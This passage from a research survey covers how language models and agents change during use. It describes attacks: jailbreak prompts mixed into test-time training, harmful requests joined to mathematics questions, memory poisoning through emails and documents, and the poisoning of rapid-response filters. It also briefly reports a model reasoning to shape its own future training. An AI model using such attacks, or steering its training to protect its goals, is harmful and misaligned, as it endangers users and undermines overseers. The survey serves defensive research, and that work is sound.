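This raises the probability of refusing from 0.60 to 0.65. If the probability starts at 0.40, the same calculation lowers it to 0.35. *Co-RL* (2026) proves that with two possible answers, this kind of self-voting always makes the model more likely to give the answer it already favours.

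Taking more votes doesn't help if the model favours the wrong answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the chance U of a wrong label into two parts:

U = B + (1 − 2B)V

B is 1 if the model's most likely answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. V is the chance that the majority vote differs from that most likely answer, and it shrinks exponentially as the number of sampled answers grows. When B is 1, U equals 1 − V, so sampling more answers makes the wrong label more certain. In the example with p = 0.4, refusal would win 17% of eight-answer votes and 4% of 64-answer votes.

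### Harmful prompts in a stream of mathematics

In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when harmful prompts enter the stream. They trained five models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on the AMC mathematics problems. They then repeated the training with added jailbreak prompts (harmful requests written to get past a model's refusals). They added six jailbreak prompts for every ten mathematics problems, so jailbreak prompts made up about 37% of the mixed stream.

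The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after training, measured on other prompts from the same collection as the added ones. An attempt counted as a success if Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the response harmful.

| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
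| Llama 3.2 1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

ASR fell in 13 of the 15 runs and rose in one. Training on mathematics alone had little effect on ASR, apart from one large fall for Llama 3.2 3B on WildJailbreak.

Khattar and colleagues conclude that training strengthens whatever behaviour dominates on the added prompts. Most results in the table fit this conclusion, but those for Qwen2.5 0.5B on the Llama artifacts, a collection of prompts tuned to defeat Llama 3 8B, do not. The Qwen model complied with 74% of these prompts before training and none afterwards.

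Their account of how the system reads an answer explains this better. The software takes the last token of each answer as its result. Refusals tend to end with the same few stock phrases, so their last tokens often match, while harmful answers end in many different ways and their votes are split. Suppose 40% of answers are refusals with the same ending and the other 60% divide evenly among six other endings. A typical vote then has about 26 refusals and six or seven answers with each of the other endings, so refusal wins almost every time even though most answers comply.

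The safety gain is therefore partly an accident of how the software extracts labels. In some preliminary tests, Khattar and colleagues gave every answer without a number the same empty label. This strengthened refusals further, but not for every model and attack.

### The cost to reasoning

The extra prompts reduced the benefit of training in every run. The table gives accuracy on the AMC problems, with a range for the three collections of jailbreak prompts. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which the researchers added 50 ordinary instructions instead of jailbreak prompts.

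| Model | Before training | Mathematics only | Harmful prompts added | Ordinary instructions added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7–13.3% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 32.3–36.0% | 33.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 1.2–6.1% | 6.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1–21.7% | 16.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 0.0–9.0% | 9.5% |

In eight of the nine Llama runs with harmful prompts, the model ended up less accurate than before training. In the logs, Llama 3 8B began many solutions with nearly the same words, whatever the problem, and Llama 3.2 1B often gave 0 as the answer, which may explain the lower accuracy.

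The smaller differences may be noise. The AMC set has only 83 problems, so each one is worth 1.2 percentage points. The paper also gives two different figures, 14.0% and 11.0%, for Llama 3 8B after training on mathematics alone. Khattar and colleagues ran the mixed streams for 350 steps instead of 250 to make up for the added prompts, but the models were still trained on about 13% fewer mathematics problems than in the runs on mathematics alone.

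The ordinary instructions also made every model more compliant with harmful requests. ASR on JailbreakV-28k rose from 27% to 38% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, from 9% to 22% for Llama 3.2 1B and from 4% to 20% for Llama 3.2 3B. It rose by two or three points for the other two models. Khattar and colleagues suggest that rewards for following instructions made the models more willing to follow any instruction, though they didn't test this explanation. In the earlier tests of session adapters, harmless queries had no such effect on average, but those adapters trained only on the user's words, while these models trained on their own helpful answers.

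### Joining a harmful request to a mathematics question

Khattar and colleagues also trained models only on prompts that each combined a harmful request with a mathematics question. For Llama 3 8B, they used harmful requests from the Llama artifacts that the model already tended to answer. After training, its ASR on JailbreakV-28k, a different collection, rose from about 1% to 45%, and its accuracy on the AMC problems fell to 3.3%. Antonelli and colleagues describe this work as a reinforcement-learning version of their attack, which trains a model on an agreeable opening.

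Joining a harmful request to a mathematics problem removes the advantage that refusals have in the vote. The label comes from the mathematics answer, so responses with very different harmful text can still agree on a number. A response that refuses the whole prompt gives no number and gets no reward. But a response that refuses the harmful request and solves the problem would get the full reward, so harmful text can be rewarded but isn't required. The attack probably depends on models tending to accept or refuse the whole prompt.

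The result varied with the requests. When the joined prompts for Llama 3 8B came from JailbreakV-28k, whose requests the model nearly always refused, ASR rose modestly until about step 100 and then returned to its starting level. The attack may therefore need requests the model already answers. Prior compliance isn't enough, though, because joined prompts made from the Llama artifacts didn't raise ASR for Qwen2.5 1.5B, which also complied with most of those requests.

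A simple filter stopped the plain harmful prompts but not the joined ones. If the winning label wasn't a number, the filter gave every answer a reward of zero, and equal rewards produce no update. With Qwen2.5 0.5B, this prevented both the change in refusals and the loss of reasoning. Joined prompts still affected both Qwen models because they produce a numeric label, and the filter ignores the rest of the response.

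None of these runs had a penalty for drifting from the original model, so they don't show how much of the effect such a penalty would prevent.

### Collapse and better pseudo-labels

Majority voting can also fail without an attacker. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model trained on science questions. On one question, its reasoning reached the correct result, 68.4 grams of sucrose, but it gave 0 as the final answer. It did the same on an unrelated question about a wheel. Because all the sampled answers agreed, each earned the full reward.

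He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) found in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that majority-vote training at first matched training with correct answers. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Tuning changed when this happened, but nearly every setting eventually got worse, and even the most stable combination of settings collapsed after about 1,000 steps. Their theory predicts that the probability of the initial majority answer converges to 1 if that answer keeps winning the vote and each update makes it more likely.

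He et al. nevertheless consider small test-time datasets safe, because training on them avoided collapse even when the model's initial answers were all wrong. That conclusion concerns reasoning accuracy, but Khattar et al. found that refusals changed on prompts outside the training set, even though their mixed streams used only about 130 prompts.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers a possible reason for the difference, which is that the success of noisy votes depends on whether errors across a batch have a shared component. Mistakes on unrelated mathematics problems may push the weights in different directions and partly cancel out. A tendency to comply is common to many prompts, so the updates it produces could add up.

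Several methods are designed to get a better label from the same model. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and also labels some answers as wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the full distribution of answers instead of only the most common one. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes labels from the model's answers to rephrased versions of the question.

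Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when agreement is weak. Their method matched or beat the best of three rivals in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. It still collapsed in two combinations, compared with three for Zuo and colleagues' original method. The original method also cut one model's accuracy on a set of mathematics questions from 39.5% to 10.9%, which the paper doesn't count as a collapse. The new method raised that model's accuracy to 45.3%.

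These changes may help when a vote is close or unstable, but a model that consistently complies with a harmful request would produce strong agreement. An outside check can correct a confident mistake. *Co-RL* takes labels from other models, and *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check popular answers. Another model could outvote harmful compliance if it refused more reliably, but a calculator wouldn't catch the problem because the number in a response to a joined prompt may be correct.

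A model might also take its own training into account when it answers. In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, report that the model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions could shape later models. They saw this in standard behavioural evaluations, not during test-time adaptation. The model appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but similar reasoning could also protect bad goals.

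## Updates stored as memory instead of weights

A language model's behaviour can also change during deployment while its weights stay fixed, because the software around it saves text from one session and adds some of it to the prompt in a later one. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of stored text: facts about the user or the setting, records of past tasks, and procedures for the agent to follow when a similar task comes up. Niu and colleagues' definition of test-time adaptation includes this kind of memory, as well as image caches for CLIP and defence systems that store past attacks. Systems usually keep memory within one user's account, but some share it among all users.

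### One cycle of memory

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) describes each session as a cycle. Let M_{t−1} be the memory before session t, and x_t the user's request.

1. **Retrieve.** A search function ρ selects relevant entries, c_t = ρ(M_{t−1}, x_t), often by comparing vectors. The software adds them to the prompt.
2. **Act.** The model works on the request, calls tools such as email or web search, and reads the results.
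3. **Write.** The system updates its memory, M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t), where τ_t is the record of the session, including the tool results and the final reply.

Untrusted text usually enters in step 2, when the agent reads an email or web page that an outsider wrote. Step 3 can turn that text into a stored note, and the next retrieval adds the note to the prompt as part of the agent's own memory. If users share a memory, another user's request can also bring in untrusted text.

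*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives a simple example. An outsider sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent stores the new address. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, the message goes to the outsider. In tests of five agents with four language models, the agents stored about 98% of the planted content, and the average activation rate was about 60%.

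Dash and colleagues identify four events that can cause an agent to write to memory. The agent may read an explicit instruction to remember something, follow a standing rule to save useful information, condense a long session into a summary, or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure. An explicit instruction specifies what to store. In the other three cases the model decides what is worth keeping, so a false statement only has to look useful to be stored.

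### How attackers have corrupted memory

The early attacks assumed that the attacker had a lot of access. In *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024), the attacker could add records directly to the memory store, and a trigger phrase was optimised so that any request containing it would retrieve those records. With less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, requests with the trigger retrieved the planted records 82% of the time and produced the attacker's intended outcome, such as a driving agent braking suddenly, 63% of the time. The trigger also had to appear in the user's request, which an outsider can rarely arrange.

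Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, removed both requirements. In their attack, MINJA, the attacker only sends requests, but the attack relies on a memory shared by all users. In one test, the attacker led a hospital agent to store cases in which it answered questions about one patient with another patient's data. Across all the tests, 98.2% of the attacker's requests produced the intended kind of record. Later, 76.8% of other users' requests about the targeted subject led the agent to repeat the attacker's reasoning.

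Harmless records can crowd out poisoned ones. On one hospital dataset, MINJA's success rate fell from 68.9% to 31.1% when the number of ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100. But the rate stayed above 80% on a second hospital dataset and a shopping task.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) tested attackers who had no access to the agent and hid text in documents that a user might ask it to read. GPT-5.5 stored 99.8% of the false memories meant to affect its conversations and 91.5% of those meant to change its actions as an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored 64.2% and 6.5%, respectively. The system retrieved at least 90% of the planted memories when a later request concerned a related subject, compared with 3–18% for unrelated requests.

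Counting all the stages together, attacks on conversations succeeded in 41.0–73.9% of tests with related requests, depending on the model. For agent actions, the range was 3.0–66.0%. Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the live web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and 24 planted the intended memory in each product. They chose attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments, so the result confirms that the products were vulnerable but can't be used to estimate how often a new attack would work.

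The design of the memory matters as well as the model. Yang and colleagues added one poisoned tool result to the first session of each run and followed the agent through later tasks. The table shows results for five memory systems, all using GPT-5.6-Luna. A run counts as affected if the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later session. For the last column, another model optimised the poison for each memory system.

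| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved poison | Later tasks affected | Runs affected | Runs affected, optimised poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Letta | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 39.8% |
| Graphiti | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 30.1% |

Graphiti stored the poison in 98.4% of runs but often failed to retrieve it. It stores whole sessions but retrieves short facts about how things are related, and in one run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the poison was missing from those facts.

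Poison can also spread to new entries. If an agent follows a planted instruction, the session's record contains the instruction's effects, and the system may store those too. With the original poison, 18–40% of the tasks that retrieved any poison retrieved one of these later copies. Optimising the poison raised this to 37–63%.

Existing memories offered some protection here too. When the memory already held about 48 harmless conversations, poison affected at most 5.3% of later tasks. It had no effect in Letta but affected 45.2% of Memora's runs at least once.

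Dash and colleagues found an even larger difference between two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, that used the same language model. OpenClaw stored the attacker's instruction in 34.25% of tests, and Hermes in 66.67%. Multiplying the storage rate for each type of attack by the share of stored entries that influenced a later session, then averaging the results, gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory into every session, which helps it remember useful information but also exposes it to poisoning. OpenClaw consults its memory only when the agent initiates a search.

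### Weaker refusals without an attacker

Memory can make an agent less safe even when nobody tampers with the memory. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent collected strategies from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests then fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

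*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in all seven models tested, using only memories from harmless tasks. In one experiment, adding these memories raised the share of harmful browser tasks the agent carried out from 37% to 51% for GPT-4o, and from 17% to 22% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. When the researchers replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length, the rates were 38% and 17%, so the longer prompt wasn't the main cause.

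The proposed explanation is that the stored experience describes how to finish a task but rarely when to refuse one. Retrieving more entries made the agent less safe. Weaker refusals don't explain every case, since in 18–39% of the household tasks that became unsafe, depending on the model, memory mainly corrected formatting errors that had stopped the agent from completing the task. Storing refusals too reduced the harm but made agents refuse harmless requests.

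A single memory may be enough to change an agent's behaviour. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service, and the agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it began to associate refunds with good ratings. The researchers used only ten test requests at each check, so the exact timing is uncertain. When they separately tested models that trained their own weights, safety declined gradually.

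### Memory and weights compared

| Question | Stored memory | Adapter for one session | Weights shared by all users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a person read the change? | Yes, if the system stores it as text | No | No |
| Can an operator delete it exactly? | The entry itself, but not always its effects on other entries | Yes, by discarding the adapter | All updates together, by restoring a saved copy; one person's contribution usually requires retraining |
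| Can an operator trace it to its source? | Yes, if entries keep a complete record of their sources | To the session, but not easily to one input | Only with detailed training records, and contributions may still be hard to separate |
| Can it reach other users? | Yes, if they share the memory | Not through the adapter | Yes |

People can inspect a stored note before an agent uses it, but this may not make memory safer than a change in weights, because a harmful note can look ordinary. A reviewer who reads "Maria's new address is…" can't tell whether it is true without asking Maria.

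Dash and colleagues tested four detectors on incoming text. The best one caught 84.4% of attacks with clear warning signs, such as an instruction to remember something, but only 42.5% of those written as plain facts or past cases. Adapting this detector to memory poisoning didn't help. However, the less obvious attacks were also less effective once stored. In Hermes, 35–62% of them influenced a later session, compared with 70–93% of the more obvious ones.

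Memory entries that are harmless individually can also be harmful as a set. In *Benign Alone, Harmful Together*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an attacking model to submit tasks that a judge would consider harmless and that would lead the agent to store equally harmless lessons. After seeing each stored lesson, the attacker chose the next task to fill a gap in the set. In a new session, agents based on GPT-5-mini complied with 78–86% of harmful requests, compared with 50–61% for the best rival attack in each test. The attacker also reworded the final request to match the stored lessons, so memory may not account for the whole success rate. Even so, a reviewer who approved entries one at a time could miss this attack.

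A reviewer would have found no malicious entries in the memories of the agents Zhao and colleagues tested. Reading the memory may also fail to reveal that entries are missing. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that a system may discard safety notes, such as a rule against running unknown code outside a protected environment, because they seem irrelevant to most tasks.

Readability is therefore a weak reason to expect memory to prevent failures. It is more useful after something has gone wrong. Shao and colleagues could find the refund that preceded the change in their agent's behaviour. If a similar change had been made in weights, they would have had only the training records to search.

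### Deleting an entry and its effects

An operator can delete a stored entry exactly, but its content may already have spread. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) describes how one private fact can pass from a conversation into a summary, a search index and a user profile. In tests reported in *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026), deleting only the stored record did nothing to stop the information from leaking, because it remained in answers, summaries, plans and cached data. Rerunning the steps that depended on the record removed every measured leak and required recomputing 133 tokens, compared with 1,235 for a full restart.

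To remove a deleted record's influence from memory, the system must know which entries depend on which sources. The method in *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) links each summary to its sources, so that it can treat a summary based only on the deleted record differently from one that also draws on other records. *AfterDeleteBench* (2026) uses source identifiers to rebuild summaries after a deletion, but cautions that these identifiers may not capture every influence on a summary's meaning.

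Source records can still help an operator recover from an attack. *memorywire*, a proposed standard format for memory operations, includes a source for each entry. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test in which 30 poisoned entries were in a memory store and seven recovery procedures competed to remove them. The score was

RC = [2EU/(E + U)] × R

where E measures how much poison the procedure removed, U how much useful memory it kept, and R how well it prevented the poison from returning. Deleting everything from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64. No automatic method could remove a harmful instruction embedded in a legitimate memory without also destroying the useful information, so the system sets such entries aside for a person to review.

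Removing one person's influence from shared weights is usually harder than deleting their stored memory. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) explains that exact methods retrain all or part of the model without the unwanted data, which takes a lot of compute. Approximate methods need less compute but may leave information that someone can still extract. Fully resetting the weights removes the person's influence completely, but it also removes useful updates.

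Neither kind of deletion can undo actions the agent has already taken, such as making a payment or sending a confidential email. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that few systems can trace and reverse the decisions that a bad memory caused.

### Reaching other users

Not every assistant has the shared memory that MINJA assumes, but developers have reasons to build one. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) proposes a system that lets agents reuse experience from other people's tasks while keeping each person's preferences separate. That separation could protect privacy, but it wouldn't by itself stop poisoning, because a harmful procedure could enter the shared memory as if it were useful experience.

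Memory systems shared by several agents need reliable access controls as well as source records. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a commercial service of this kind. The service could reconstruct the source of every memory tested, but its access restrictions had a gap when an agent requested a memory by its identifier. The gap has since been fixed.

A poisoned entry in a shared memory would probably affect fewer requests than a harmful change to shared weights, because the system has to retrieve the entry first. Pulipaka and colleagues found that unrelated requests rarely retrieved false memories. But the retrieval step gives less protection when an entry applies to many tasks, or when the system loads its whole memory into every session, as Hermes does.

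## Systems that update their own defences during use

Some systems change during use to become safer. They learn from each attack so that similar attacks fail in future. This also gives attackers an opportunity, because their attacks become the training data.

### Image models that adapt to resist attack

A standard adversarial example is designed to fool a model that doesn't change. Developers of adaptive defences hoped a model that adjusts to each input would be harder to fool. Some of these defences clean up the image before the model classifies it. Others change the model's weights, statistics or internal activations.

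*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) retested nine of these defences with attacks suited to each. The table shows results for five of them on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy is the model's accuracy on attacked images, and the last column compares running time with the same network without the defence.

| Defence | Published robust accuracy | Retested | Same network without the defence | Running time |
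|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential-equation layer | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% | 2× |
| Cleaning with a hand-written objective | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% | 8× |
| Cleaning with the help of extra images | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% | 407× |
| Cleaning with a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% | 176× |
| Cleaning with a self-supervised objective | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 518× |

The published figures were too high for all nine defences. Four defences made an already robust network worse, by between 1 and 5.5 percentage points. The generative model substantially improved an unprotected network, but ordinary adversarial training gives better results with much less computation at run time.

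The original tests of the differential-equation layer show how such errors arise. Its developers relied partly on images prepared against the unprotected network. Their attack software, AutoAttack, returns the original image when it can't find a change that fools the network. Because that network was fairly robust, most of the "attacked" images were unaltered. The defence scored 60.9% in a rerun of this test, but 52.2% when Croce and colleagues made sure that every image carried an attack.

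Models that learn from the test batch raise a further difficulty, which Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021) analyse in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*. As in the Distribution Invading Attack, every change to the images also changes the model, but here the attacker wants the model to misclassify the altered images themselves. The attacker's problem is

max_U L(Γ(U), U)

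where U is the set of altered images, Γ(U) is the model after adapting to them, and L is its loss on them. An attack computed against the original model may fail only because the defence has since replaced that model.

Chen and colleagues therefore searched for one set of images that fools the range of models the defence would produce from similar sets. They tested this attack on DENT, which makes almost the same update as Tent but starts from the original weights for each batch. DENT had appeared to add more than 20 points to the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks when tested with AutoAttack, but it added less than three against the adaptive attack. It failed completely against an attacker who could also collect many images and choose the order in which to send them.

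One approach did significantly improve robustness against every attack the researchers tried. It repeated adversarial training for each new batch, using random choices made only after the attacker had committed to the images. But retraining a network for every batch would take too much computation for most services. Kinds of randomness that take less computation may not be enough, since SAFER's random alterations failed against an attacker who could calculate gradients through them.

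### Defences for CLIP

Similar claims have since appeared for vision-language models. *TAPT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts CLIP's prompts to each test image. It uses TPT's entropy loss, but also adjusts the prompts to move the mean and variance of the image's internal features towards reference values from ImageNet. Some of those values come from prompts trained on clean images and some from prompts trained on adversarial ones. The method takes one gradient step and resets the prompts before the next image or batch.

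TAPT improved CLIP's robustness to AutoAttack by at least 48.9% across 11 datasets. The paper assumes a white-box attacker, but its attack formula maximises the loss of CLIP's two encoders and leaves out the adaptation step. As described, the attack isn't adaptive, so the gain could shrink as DENT's did.

TAPT's reset confines any mistake to one image or batch. Some newer CLIP defences instead build up a cache from the test stream, as TDA does. Testers would have to check both whether the current image fools the model and whether early attacks harm later users.

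### Learning a filter from a few attacks

Many language-model services use a separate filter, or guardrail, to screen requests and answers. A filter that never changes can miss new jailbreaks. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports that LlamaGuard-8B caught 72% of plainly worded harmful requests, but only 50%, 20% and 12%, respectively, of requests that used three kinds of jailbreak absent from its training data.

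Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed updating the filter soon after each new attack appears. Their method has four steps:

1. The service finds a successful attack, perhaps after the answer has already reached the user.
2. A language model writes many variants that use the same technique to ask for other harmful things.
3. The service trains the filter on these variants, along with ordinary requests.
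4. The new filter screens later requests.

In the experiments, another language model judged which attacks had succeeded. A company could use human reviewers for this step.

The researchers gave the filter one example of each of six attack strategies. The ASR, here the share of attempts that drew a harmful answer, fell more than 240-fold for the same strategies and more than 15-fold for altered versions of them. The average ASR across both kinds of test was 1.3% with 1,000 attempts at writing variants per strategy, compared with about 12% without the variants.

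Wrongful refusals rose only slightly, but this result may be optimistic because the ordinary requests used for training and for the refusal test both came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may have done well partly by learning what WildChat requests look like. They also warn that this approach isn't enough when a single harmful answer could cause serious damage, because the service can respond to an attack only after encountering it.

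*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate version in production at the technology company Sangfor. Staff confirm each new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half of them harmless, and the system checks the labels. When the threat is a new harmful subject, such as gambling, the harmless examples cover that subject too, including requests for material that discourages it. This should limit wrongful refusals, because the filter can't succeed just by blocking every mention of gambling.

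The system adapts to a new threat in 16–24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40–90 hours for the manual process. In two months it dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. On six of the threats, the updated filter outperformed fixed filters, including some several times its size.

Other designs label inputs automatically. *AdaptiveGuard* treats inputs that look unfamiliar as new attacks and trains an adapter on them. But an unfamiliar request may be harmless, and Ming and colleagues point out that harmful requests in ordinary language may never trigger the update.

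*GuardrailAgent* (2026) keeps its knowledge in a searchable memory. It checks both the request and the answer. If the answer check catches an attack that the request check missed, it saves the request as a candidate for the memory. It also searches regularly for new research on jailbreaks. Memory can help only after someone has recorded an attack, and according to Ming and colleagues, such guardrails generalise poorly to variants.

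### Training the model itself to refuse

A system can also update the language model that it is protecting. In *Test-Time Immunization*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced TIM, which works as follows:

1. After the model answers, a small classifier reads its internal activations and decides whether the answer is harmful.
2. If it is, the system stores the request together with a refusal.
3. The system trains an adapter on the stored pairs, mixed with ordinary questions and answers to discourage over-refusal.
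4. It also trains the classifier on the attacks it has caught.

The table shows how often models failed to refuse attacks and how often they refused ordinary requests. In the variant, the classifier uses activations that change as the adapter trains.

| Model and type of attack | Attacks not refused, before → TIM | Wrongful refusals, before | Wrongful refusals, TIM | Wrongful refusals, variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
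| Llama 2 7B, text | 99.2% → 2.6% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, text | 94.3% → 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 19.7% |
| LLaVA 7B, images | 99.8% → 1.0% | 0.2% | 2.3% | 10.7% |
| LLaVA 13B, images | 100% → 4.8% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 3.8% |

In all four tests, TIM refused every attack in the second half of the stream. Its classifier caught only 40% of harmful answers on Llama 3, but those were enough to train the adapter. However, each test used only one kind of attack, so a model could do well by learning to recognise that kind. The ordinary requests came from general instruction sets, so the low refusal rates may not hold for harmless questions about dangerous subjects.

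The variant's results show how a defence can become too strict even without an attacker. Yu and colleagues explain that training the adapter disrupts the classifier, which then labels more ordinary answers as harmful. The requests that led to those answers enter the refusal training, and the model refuses more ordinary requests. TIM breaks this loop by having the classifier use an earlier layer that the adapter can't change. The variant also lacks a special token that helps the classifier summarise the answer, so the loop may not account for the whole difference between the variant and TIM.

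Developers can reduce their reliance on live attacks by generating their own. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, trained one model to invent jailbreaks and another to refuse them. Two further models labelled the answers as safe or harmful. They counted an attack as successful if at least one of eight attempts at the same harmful goal worked. The attacker's success rate fell from 73% to 4% after the defender's training. More training for the attacker raised it to 9%, and another round for the defender lowered it to 7%.

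Protection against other attacks was less complete. One jailbreak left out of training succeeded 100% of the time against the original model, 96% after one round and 38% after two. Average performance on general benchmarks stayed at about 56%, but accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 75.4% to 68.5%. These benchmarks don't directly measure wrongful refusals, which the researchers tried to prevent by adding examples of harmless requests that sound dangerous. Ordinary users don't supply the attacks, so they have no direct way to poison this kind of training.

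### Adjusting one request at a time

Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Safety Alignment*, adjust the embeddings, the vectors that represent the words of the user's request, without changing the model's weights. OpenAI's moderation service scores the model's answer in 13 categories of harm, and the method tries to lower the highest score.

Neither the service nor the process of writing an answer provides a usable gradient. The method therefore estimates one by adding random noise to the embeddings X and seeing how the harm score Φ changes:

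g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μU_i) − Φ(X))/μ]·U_i

X ← X − ηg/‖g‖

Here U_i is the noise in the i-th of N copies, μ sets its size, and η is the length of the step. Suppose an answer scores 0.6. If noise in one direction lowers the score to 0.5 and noise in another raises it to 0.7, the step moves towards the first direction and away from the second. The method stops when the score falls below 0.1. The adjusted vectors always remained closest to the original words.

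On 2,000 harmful requests written as jailbreaks, the method reduced the number of answers flagged by the moderation service from 218 to zero for Llama 3.1 8B and from 165 to zero for Qwen3 14B. For the much smaller Gemma 3 1B, the number fell from 278 to 59. Optimisation took an average of 12 to 28 seconds per request, depending on the model.

These results depend heavily on the moderation service, because its scores both guide the method and measure its success. If the service scores a harmful answer as safe, the method leaves it unchanged and the test counts it as safe. Harm scores also didn't rise on 210 harmless requests, but this doesn't rule out wrongful refusals, since a polite refusal would score low too. This risk is probably small for most ordinary requests, because the method stops making changes once an answer scores below 0.1.

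The adjustment disappears after each request, so it can't affect later users. Antonelli and colleagues cite this work as an early use of test-time changes for alignment, but warn that similar changes can help attackers. When Saglam and Kalogerias reversed their method to seek harmful answers, it failed. They think small random changes rarely reach the narrow regions where jailbreaks work. Training a model's weights on text an attacker chose is a much more direct way to weaken refusals.

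### Teaching a defence the wrong lesson

An attacker could teach a defence that learns during use to accept harmful requests or to refuse legitimate ones. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested both attacks on a rapid-response filter. The attacker submits working jailbreaks and wants the service to catch them, because a language model then writes variants of them as training data. The attacker can't change any labels or ordinary requests, but can include text in the jailbreaks that misleads the model writing the variants.

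The filter's training set had 6,000 examples, half of them ordinary requests. The attacker needed only 18 jailbreaks to poison 1% of it, because each one produced about three training examples.

Over-refusal attacks make the filter associate a harmless feature with danger. When the attacker targeted multiple-choice questions and poisoned 1% of the data, the filter blocked every such question in the main test, compared with almost none without poisoning. When the attacker targeted one of five academic subjects, such as professional law, the filter blocked an average of 77.8% of harmless questions on that subject and 4.7% on others. It also learned to block 95% of harmless requests that mentioned ChatGPT, but fewer than 12% of those that mentioned Claude or Gemini. A provider that monitors only its overall refusal rate might not notice such a narrow attack.

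Over-refusal can also weaken safety. If a filter blocks too many legitimate users, the provider may raise the score at which it blocks a request, which lets more harmful requests through.

The other attack teaches the filter to treat a chosen subject, such as Harry Potter, as a sign of safety, so the attacker can get a harmful request past it by mentioning that subject. With the same 1% of poisoned data, the filter missed 87% of general harmful requests that mentioned the subject, and 96% in the strongest result. It even missed jailbreaks that used techniques it had been trained to catch. Huang and colleagues trained their filters to at least 90% accuracy on held-out examples of every attack strategy, so an ordinary accuracy test could easily miss the problem.

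These experiments show that both kinds of corruption can work against rapid response, which Huang and colleagues note is part of Anthropic's safeguards. They tested their own version, built with Llama Guard 4 and Google's Gemini models, so the success rates may not apply to Anthropic's system.

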